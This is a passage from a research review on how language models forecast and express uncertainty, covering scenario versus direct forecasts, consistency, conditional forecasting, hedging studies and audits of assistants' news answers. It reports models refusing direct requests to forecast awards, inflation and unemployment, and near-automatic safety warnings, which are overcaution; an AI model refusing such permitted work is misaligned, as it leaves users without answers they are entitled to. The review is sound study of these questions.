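| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (*CODA*) | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to choose almost half the time and named several people in another 26% of its answers. It chose Smith in 19% and Denzel Washington in 7%, so when it picked one person, it was right about 73% of the time. For Best Actress, counting only answers that named one person raises the direct figure from 13% to about 22%, still well below the 42% in stories.

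As with the biased coin, these percentages are not forecasts, because a writer who thinks Smith has a 60% chance could sensibly have him win in every story. There were only five awards, so the hundred repetitions mostly measured the model's consistency.

Pham and Cunningham checked whether the models had been trained on later news, which could explain GPT-4's perfect results for Kotsur. They asked for lottery numbers, basketball results and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and both models failed. GPT-4's poor result for Best Picture also counts against a leak, since a news report on the winners would probably have included the main award.

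Both models refused every direct request to predict inflation and unemployment. But they gave monthly figures in a scene where Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, looked back on the past year. The range of GPT-4's unemployment figures included the official rate in every month. Its inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. When the speaker was an unnamed economist lecturing to students, only four of GPT-4's monthly ranges included the actual inflation rate.

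Pham and Cunningham then told the models about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas. This information was true and relevant, but it made GPT-4's inflation figures lower and less accurate. GPT-4 therefore gave different figures for the same month depending on who was speaking and what the prompt mentioned. Because it did not answer direct questions, nobody can tell which of these figures, if any, matched what it would have forecast.

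### Scripts and direct forecasts on the same questions

In 2025, Lu tested 12 models on questions from Metaculus, using both direct forecasts and stories, and found that most did worse in stories. The direct prompt told each model to act as a superforecaster. The story prompt asked for a short film script set the day after the event, in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock state the probability that the forecasters' own models had given it. Both prompts included the same news summaries. The table shows Brier scores for the median of five answers, where lower is better.

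| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Second set, direct | Second set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
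| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

Direct forecasts were more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Qwen3-235B did slightly better in scripts on both sets, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Qwen3-32B did better in scripts by a wider margin on the second set, but slightly worse on the first.

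The main set has 334 questions and the second has 130, but Lu doesn't state how many scripts contained a usable probability. The standard errors suggest that many in the main set did not. Larger samples have smaller standard errors, and for direct forecasts the main set's are about a third smaller than the second set's, roughly as expected. For scripts, they are only about 6% smaller on average. The main-set script scores may therefore come from far fewer than 334 questions, and those could be unusually hard or easy. The second set seems safer for comparing scripts with direct forecasts, and on it o3's score was only 0.017 worse in scripts, compared with 0.063 on the main set.

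The prompts also differed in ways other than storytelling. The direct prompt told models to start from how often similar events happen and to weigh the arguments on each side. The script prompt told them to stay within 150 words and to write experts who were never wrong. Lu added the second instruction because some models otherwise wrote scenes in which the experts sighed over a failed prediction. The two Claude models were still too cautious in scripts, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time, although characters who are never wrong and already know the result might be expected to give extreme probabilities.

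Lu's results don't necessarily contradict Pham and Cunningham's. Asking for a story can easily produce more accurate forecasts than asking directly if a model often refuses direct questions, but Lu's models nearly always answered them. Both studies compared only accuracy, and nobody seems to have repeated either comparison with 2026 models.

### How to turn a scenario into a forecast

A scenario can still contribute to a forecast, as it does for Metaculus's own bots. To use the property-crash story this way, an assistant would first replace its opening with a condition that someone can check, such as "US commercial property prices fall by at least 30% during 2027." It would then estimate three probabilities. Suppose the condition has a 4% chance, and the chance that unemployment exceeds 10% before July 2028 is 15% if the condition is met and 2.5% if not. (All three figures are invented.)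 The overall chance is

0.04 × 0.15 + 0.96 × 0.025 = 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.03

or 3%. Only a fifth of this comes from the property crash. The bank losses and business closures in the middle of the story are reasons for the 15%, so the assistant shouldn't multiply by their chances again.

The assistant should estimate these probabilities together. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to a commercial forecasting system, explains that the system forecasts both branches together because estimates from separate runs would diverge. In one example, the system estimates a restoration date for each of three possible causes and another without assuming a cause.

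Separate answers often contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future share returns, with each question in a new conversation. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall and a 38% chance of a small rise, which add up to 78%, but an 82% chance of one or the other. Someone who could bet at those odds could profit whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar measure a model's inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed profit. This profit varied about a hundredfold between models, although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

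The researchers looked for the causes using one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less consistent when they also asked about combinations of events, such as returns on two different days. This is a concern for scenarios, which combine many events. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also made the answers less consistent. But the contradictions almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions about a single day in one reply. The study covers only share returns, and its measure combines every kind of contradiction, so it doesn't show how often models make the error that the Istanbul forecasters made.

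### Conditional and causal forecasts in simulated worlds

A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show what would happen if someone made the condition true. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a property crash could be a symptom of a recession that has already begun, in which case preventing the crash might do little for employment.

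*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes the conditional probability P(Y | X), the chance of Y in cases where X happens, from the causal probability P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. A government deciding whether to rescue the property market needs the causal probability. Nobody can score a causal forecast directly in the real world, because the government either intervenes or doesn't.

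According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, as if they had not fully understood the concept. The institute doesn't seem to have published the numbers. It has since tested newer models in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, where researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often something happens.

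Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each 1,000 times for *ForecastBench-Sim*, a November paper with the same main title as the earlier one. They treated the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability. They gave 24 models a report on the game and asked questions such as whether one civilization would capture a city from another. They then gave the models one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again. The test used 400 fact-question pairs.

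When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they often moved them too far or not far enough. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Accuracy fell most when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as when a model was told that a civilization had lost cities and then had to forecast how many it would have later.

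The average squared difference between the new forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119, which corresponds to a typical error of about 34 percentage points. No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact and used the frequency of similar events in other games, which scored 0.064. However, most of the error had little to do with conditional reasoning. Someone who knew the true probability before the fact was revealed, and didn't update it afterward, would have scored 0.015. The models' first forecasts were already poor, so the test is better evidence that they don't know how Freeciv games develop than that they can't handle conditions. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, and more reasoning might have helped.

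Models did better on a causal question in a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues told the models that a quarter, half or 90% of a population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would become infected afterwards. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The researchers also told the models how well the vaccine worked, but a user who asks about a bank rescue can't supply such a figure.

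Turning a scenario into a forecast also requires the probability of its condition, which is often low. Lee and colleagues tested models on rare events in a city simulator, using questions whose true probabilities averaged 1.5%. Every model overestimated these probabilities, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. Some overestimation was inevitable, because the researchers picked events they knew to be rare and the models had less information. The more capable models overestimated less. Still, if assistants make the same mistake about the economy, a stated 4% chance of a property crash could be much too high, and that error would carry over into the overall forecast.

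### What a model's scenario reveals about its forecast

If a model writes a story in which unemployment passes 10%, the user learns that the model can describe a way for this to happen. The story may also show which causes the model associates with mass unemployment, and these can suggest conditions to ask about. It reveals very little about the probability the model would give if asked for a forecast, especially if the user chose the ending.

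Even a probability inside a story is a poor guide. Lu's scripts gave explicit probabilities for resolvable questions, based on the same news as the direct forecasts, but o3's scores still differed between the two formats. If o3's direct forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the gap of 0.017 on the second set would mean that the script probabilities typically differed from them by about 13 percentage points, and the gap of 0.063 on the main set would mean a difference of about 25 points.

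A user who wants a forecast should therefore ask for one directly. An assistant that offers a scenario could put the relevant probabilities before it, as in this example with the invented figures from above:

> There is about a 3% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% before July 2028. The story below assumes that commercial property prices fall by at least 30% in 2027, which has about a 4% chance. If they do, the chance of unemployment above 10% rises to about 15%.

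Giving the forecast first also keeps the story from influencing it. Neither Lu nor Pham and Cunningham tested whether writing a scenario changes the probability a model gives later in the same conversation. A remark about a phone battery made one model's forecasts less consistent, so a vivid account of a banking crisis might well affect forecasts too.

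## Measurements of how assistants word uncertainty

Someone who asks an assistant about the future without requesting a probability has to judge its confidence from the wording of the answer. Researchers have measured such wording mostly with factual questions with known answers, such as what a country's capital is. The main exception is an experiment on risk communication, in which models described possible future events such as floods, but the researchers supplied the probabilities. An audit of answers about news also included a few statements about the future.

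### Hedges on right and wrong answers

The models of 2023 rarely hedged unless asked to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as computer security. Only about 5% of the answers to a plain prompt contained any expression of certainty or doubt, although a single-letter answer leaves little room for one. When the prompt asked how sure they were, the models used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones. The wording was a weak guide to accuracy, since 47% of all the confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the doubtful ones.

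In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five newer open-weight models on 142 factual questions without asking how sure they were. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% compared with 11.1%).

A common measure of how well a signal separates two groups is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the more doubtful wording, counting a tie as half. It is 1 if the wording separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it is useless. In this study, the wrong answer has a hedge and the right one doesn't in 0.247 × 0.889, or 22%, of pairs. Both have a hedge or neither does in another 70%. This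 gives

0.22 + 0.70 / 2 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a finer scale that also separates emphatic answers ("definitely") from ordinary unhedged ones. By comparison, the model that estimated its own chances of resolving mathematical conjectures scored 0.71 on this measure, even though its estimates were far too high.

About 44% of all the answers were wrong, including 64% of those with a hedge and 40% of those without one. A user therefore had reason to trust an answer without a hedge only slightly more than the average answer.

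The 75.3% includes wrong answers that used "likely" or "generally", so it isn't the share that sounded certain. The researchers grouped those words with plain statements, while counting "I think" and "might" as hedges. Only 2.1% of wrong answers were emphatic. "Likely" may be the most important word in an answer about the future, so the scale would need changing before anyone used it on forecasts. The two raters also disagreed often about hedges until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

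Sadi and colleagues also asked each question without its subject. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of their guesses were wrong, compared with 39% of their answers to the complete questions. They hedged wrong guesses about as often as other wrong answers, and only 27 of 471 answers mentioned an assumption or the missing information. Questions about the future often have similar gaps, and if an assistant fills in a missing country or date without saying so, the user can't tell what it has forecast.

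Prompts can make the wording more informative. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used human ratings to convert hedges into confidence scores. They compared plain questions with a prompt telling the model to hedge when unsure and a prompt asking it to give its confidence as a number. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

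| Question set | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Numbers separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as hedges did on every dataset, but they weren't always better calibrated. On NQ-Open, the expected calibration error was 0.32 for numbers and 0.21 for hedges. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence, so a model can get a good AUROC by declining the hardest questions, even if it expresses confidence the same way in all its other answers.

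These measurements can't be applied directly to forecasts, because even an ideal forecaster will say "probably" about some events that then don't happen. A better test is calibration, meaning whether the events that an assistant calls "likely" happen about as often as its readers expect. Nobody seems to have run this test on assistants' ordinary answers about the future.

### What numbers models attach to probability words

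Such a test would also have to establish what "likely" means to the model and to the reader. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions. These were "likely", "very likely" and "probable", their opposites, and "certain", "almost certain", "even chance", "possible" and "impossible". The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones. The researchers compared the results with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of people.

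On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" nearly the same probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. Kent had reserved this word for events whose odds he could not estimate, and assistants would do better to avoid it in forecasts.

The models also tended to give the other words higher numbers than people do. One way to measure the difference is to add the numbers for each pair of opposite words, which would total 100 if the words were exact opposites.

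| Pair | Total for people | Total for models |
|---|---|---|
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The models' total for "unlikely" and "likely" is almost 11 points higher, or about 5 points per word. The average difference is about 4 points for "improbable" and "probable", and 1 point for the "very" pair. These gaps are much smaller than the disagreement Kent found among his colleagues, but they could matter for rare events. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may feel safer than the model's own estimate justifies.

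That warning depends on a model using "unlikely" for the same probabilities it takes the word to mean. To check this, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then separately asked what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Even GPT-5.5's average error could be serious for rare events, since it would turn a 3% chance into 7.5%. But the study gives only an average over the whole scale, so the errors for rare events may be smaller.

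This test presented the words without any event attached. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true. If that also happens with forecasts, an assistant could interpret an analyst's "likely" as a probability closer to its own estimate.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) used prompts that were closer to real questions about the future. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and said that another system had predicted them. In one prompt, the estimates were for catastrophic floods in a region next year. Others were about cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. The models had to choose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally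 unlikely" to "virtually certain".

The main score measured whether a model chose stronger terms for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving terms unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, followed by two Qwen3 models at 0.78 and 0.70. In a separate check against reference values from the IPCC and other published research, GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points. Most of the models were small, so their poor results are weak evidence about leading assistants. GPT-5.4's result suggests that a capable model can use an official scale when the prompt lists the terms and the probability is already known. In an ordinary chat, the assistant also has to estimate the probability, and the user doesn't know which scale it is using.

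### Passing on other people's claims

Assistants often answer questions about the future by reporting what others have said. To do this well, they have to track whether a source knew something, believed it or only raised it as a possibility.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on settled facts and false versions of them. In one task, a user states a belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and asks, "Do I believe that?" The answer is yes even if the belief is false. The models confirmed that the user held the belief 92.1% of the time when it was true but only 54.4% when it was false. For false beliefs held by someone called James or Mary, the figure was 80.7%.

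The models seem to have judged whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of stating a belief. The models were 50 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points less accurate with "I seriously doubt". In about 43% of a sample of written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When they did this for a false claim, they confirmed the user's belief only 25% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. Telling them not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think".

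The models could therefore usually separate the belief from the fact once the prompt made the task clear. The question "Do I believe that?" is also odd, and a user who mentions a false belief may well want a correction. But the distinction matters when an assistant summarizes a meeting at which one person expected a recession and another doubted it. A forecast can't yet be checked against the facts, so these studies can't show whether a model would replace those opinions with its own.

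Other experiments suggest that models respond to how a source words a claim. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open-weight models false statements in 19 styles. The models were more likely to accept that London is the capital of France if the prompt included an instruction to remember it or attributed it to an authority. They were less likely to accept it if the prompt used "might be" or attributed the belief to somebody's brother. Counterfactual sentences beginning with "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany" were also among the least persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for scenarios, because it suggests that models don't treat every sentence as a fact. However, the largest model tested had only about 30 billion parameters, and the models answered yes-or-no questions instead of writing summaries.

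#### Qualifications that disappear in summaries

A model can detect a qualification and still leave it out of its answer. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

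A summary can change what a finding means by omitting certain details. Suppose a study found that 200 firms in one country hired fewer graduates after adopting AI. The summary "AI reduces graduate hiring" omits the country, the period and the kind of firm, and makes a past result sound like a general law that will hold next year. Peters and Chin-Yee used texts that reported research findings, not forecasts. The same kind of omission would do particular damage to a conditional forecast, because without its condition it becomes a different forecast. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may no longer apply.

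The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC have checked answers from the products that people use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, and most were about current or recent events. The journalists found significant problems with the separation of opinion from fact in 6% of the answers and minor ones in about another 17%. For example, Copilot stated as fact a politician's opinion, taken from an interview, that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history.

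The rate of significant problems of this kind ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, perhaps partly because their journalists applied different standards. In the BBC's own tests, the rate fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% about six months later, although the two rounds used different questions and some different versions of the assistants.

The audit also found missing qualifications that changed what a number meant. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events that researchers had analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

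In another case, assistants left out a forecast's probability. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, a US Geological Survey model estimated a 35% chance that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the toll could exceed 10,000. That was not false, but "could" would fit a 1% chance equally well. Perplexity gave the range but added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which wrongly presented a forecast as an unconfirmed count.

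### Past events described as future ones

The journalists found that outdated information was one of the most common factual problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT and Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, six months after he had won. In one of these answers, the assistant cited a page that had the correct information.

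A knowledge cutoff can explain some such errors, but all four assistants could search the web. Searching can also cause errors, because an old page can describe something as current or planned. Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The statement was presumably correct in 2006, but Copilot made it false by repeating it without a date.

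The EBU doesn't give a separate count of errors about time, so the audit doesn't show how common they were. It also fixed its questions well in advance, which left out most fast-moving stories. But the assistants have changed since the audit, and OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model by October 2025.

Controlled tests are scarce. In one example from Suzgun and colleagues, a user told GPT-4o that she believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. They had, but the model relied on older knowledge and failed to confirm that she believed it. Sadi and colleagues planned 30 questions about events after the models' training cutoff but did not run them. No study seems to have measured the opposite error, reporting a plan or rumour as something that has happened.

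Researchers could test this by asking assistants about plans that people kept, postponed or cancelled, both before and after the planned date. The missing US unemployment rate for October 2025 would make a good question, because an assistant working from an old release calendar might say that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figure on schedule. A fair test would run each question with and without search, since old training data and misread old pages need different fixes.

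### Caveats that carry no information

An assistant can also hedge too much. "Nobody can predict the economy with certainty" is true whether the chance of 10% unemployment is 3% or 60%. It may help someone who doesn't realize that forecasts can fail, but it doesn't help anyone tell a strong forecast from a weak one. It also falls short of the calibration Anthropic asks of Claude.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to describe how uncertain each simulated prediction was. The models could choose from seven terms between "completely certain" and "completely uncertain", but they mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data. No model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37.

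The low scores were partly due to the task. For a prediction near 55%, the simulated estimates typically varied by about 7 percentage points in the least certain case and 1.6 in the most certain. Few people would call either "completely uncertain", and there is no official scale for choosing the right term, yet models lost points for leaving terms unused. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even so, a user who reads "somewhat certain" in nearly every answer learns almost nothing from it. A range such as "between 48% and 62%" would be more useful.

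Safety warnings can become just as routine. Sadi and colleagues asked five models 50 harmless questions about dangerous things, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models included a warning in 91% of answers to anonymous users, 94% to self-described physicians, 90% to self-described researchers and 99% to self-described patients. The warnings therefore depended little on what the user was likely to know already. They could still be useful, because every question involved a real danger. The study included no questions on harmless subjects, so it can't show whether the models also warn people when there is no danger.

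The same problem affects any attempt to improve hedging by counting hedges. A developer could cut the share of wrong answers that lack a hedge from 75.3% to zero by training a model to begin every answer with "I think". The AUROC would then fall from 0.56 to 0.5, and users would lose the little information the wording had given them.

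## Experiments on how people read assistants' hedges

A hedge is useful only if it changes what the reader believes or does. To test whether hedges do this, researchers show people answers with different wording and measure how much they trust each answer. Most of these experiments use factual questions or puzzles. In two others, people forecast real events with an assistant's help, which is closer to asking an assistant about the future.

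### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the US each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanation and estimated the chance that each was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its word probabilities, which readers couldn't see.

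In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations in which the model said it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". To simulate an assistant that hedges when it should, the researchers kept only the ratings for which this wording matched the model's confidence. In the table, a higher AUROC means the confidence ratings better separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
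|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers, usual explanation | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers, matched hedges | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Model | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers, usual explanation | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers, matched hedges | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Model | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | Readers, usual explanation | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers, matched hedges | 0.111 | 0.689 |

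With the usual explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o was right on only 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Readers who generally trust an assistant overestimate its accuracy by less when it is right more often.

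Matched hedges helped with all three models. The benefit shown in the table is somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the confidence levels that counted as "sure" and "not sure" to get the best results from the same data. For GPT-3.5, AUROC averaged 0.65 and calibration error averaged 0.20 over all the levels they tried, still better than with the usual explanations.

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest answers gave only the model's choice and its stated confidence. Readers trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling which answers were right (the AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest answers). If the same happens with questions about the future, a page of reasoning will make a forecast more convincing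 even if it adds no useful evidence. A scenario's length would make it more convincing, as would its vivid detail.

Matched hedges helped participants judge the model's accuracy but did not improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. The participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Similarly, a user who learns that a recession forecast is shaky may have no better forecast to replace it with, but she can still borrow less or wait for more evidence.

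### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges stop people from accepting wrong answers. They asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one of these three groups, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

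| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Compared with answers that had no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and increased accuracy, but not significantly. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better. The only significant difference between the two groups was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

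Comparing individual answers within each group gives a different result. An impersonal hedge significantly reduced agreement with the answer it introduced, from 84.7% to 70.9%. A first-person hedge reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while "It's not clear" made them doubt only the answer it introduced.

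Participants' written comments afterwards fit this explanation. People who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Forecasters need to make a similar distinction. "It's unclear who will win" suggests the race is close, but "I'm not sure who will win" could also mean the assistant hasn't looked at the polls.

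Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Hedges could still help because half of the answers were wrong, which made more caution a good policy. Their exploratory analysis shows the trade-off. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, the average effect of adding a hedge would be

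0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7 ≈ −9

or a loss of about 9 percentage points. The same calculation gives a loss of about 2 points for first-person hedges. Random hedges are therefore likely to do harm once an assistant is usually right.

The hedges also worked partly by sending people to other sources. The share of participants who searched the web rose from 23.0% to 34.1% when an answer had a first-person hedge. A search can settle a medical question, but a reader who doubts a forecast of next year's unemployment rate can only look for more evidence or other forecasts. A bare "I'm not sure" therefore helps that reader less than it helped these participants.

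Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, cites Kim and colleagues' experiment in support of first-person hedges. The guide's examples include "I am 60% confident that", although the experiment did not test hedges with numbers. The guide also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with actual users.

### The same hedge in different languages

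Zhou and colleagues measured how often readers would rely on answers introduced by different English phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I am sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was also 84% for "It's most likely", which is worrying for forecasts because the most likely of several outcomes can still be improbable. The published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests each is based on about 25 responses, so small differences between phrases mean little.

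In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou extended this work to French, German and Japanese. For each language, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English and asked them 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. Participants chose whether to use an AI's answer or look it up later. They saw only the beginning of the response, such as "I think it's...", so the answer could not affect their choice.

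The researchers multiplied the share of people who relied on confident phrases by the share of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong. They call the result the risk of overreliance.

| Language | Relied on confident phrases | Confident answers that were wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
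| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The Japanese result is surprising because GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, than in English, where about 4% did. Japanese speakers commonly soften statements with phrases such as "I think", so readers may take such phrases as politeness. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

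The risk figures are less reliable than this comparison. They combine readers' reactions to geography questions with GPT-4o's errors on exam questions. They also cover only confidently worded answers, so they don't measure how often a user would be misled overall. The models produced these phrases because the prompt included examples of them.

An assistant that translates "I think unemployment will fall" word for word may change how much a reader relies on the forecast. Adding a number should reduce the problem, as it did for readers of climate reports in 17 languages. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely more on plain answers than on answers with confident phrases. If this is true of forecasts, readers might trust the plain statement "Unemployment will not exceed 10%" as much as "I am certain that it won't".

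### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so their experiment doesn't show how much a hedge could help if it appeared only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with a puzzle. A person sees a pattern and describes the next piece, and an AI picks a matching piece and places it. The person can't see the AI's board, so if two pieces fit the description, the AI may place the wrong one without the person noticing.

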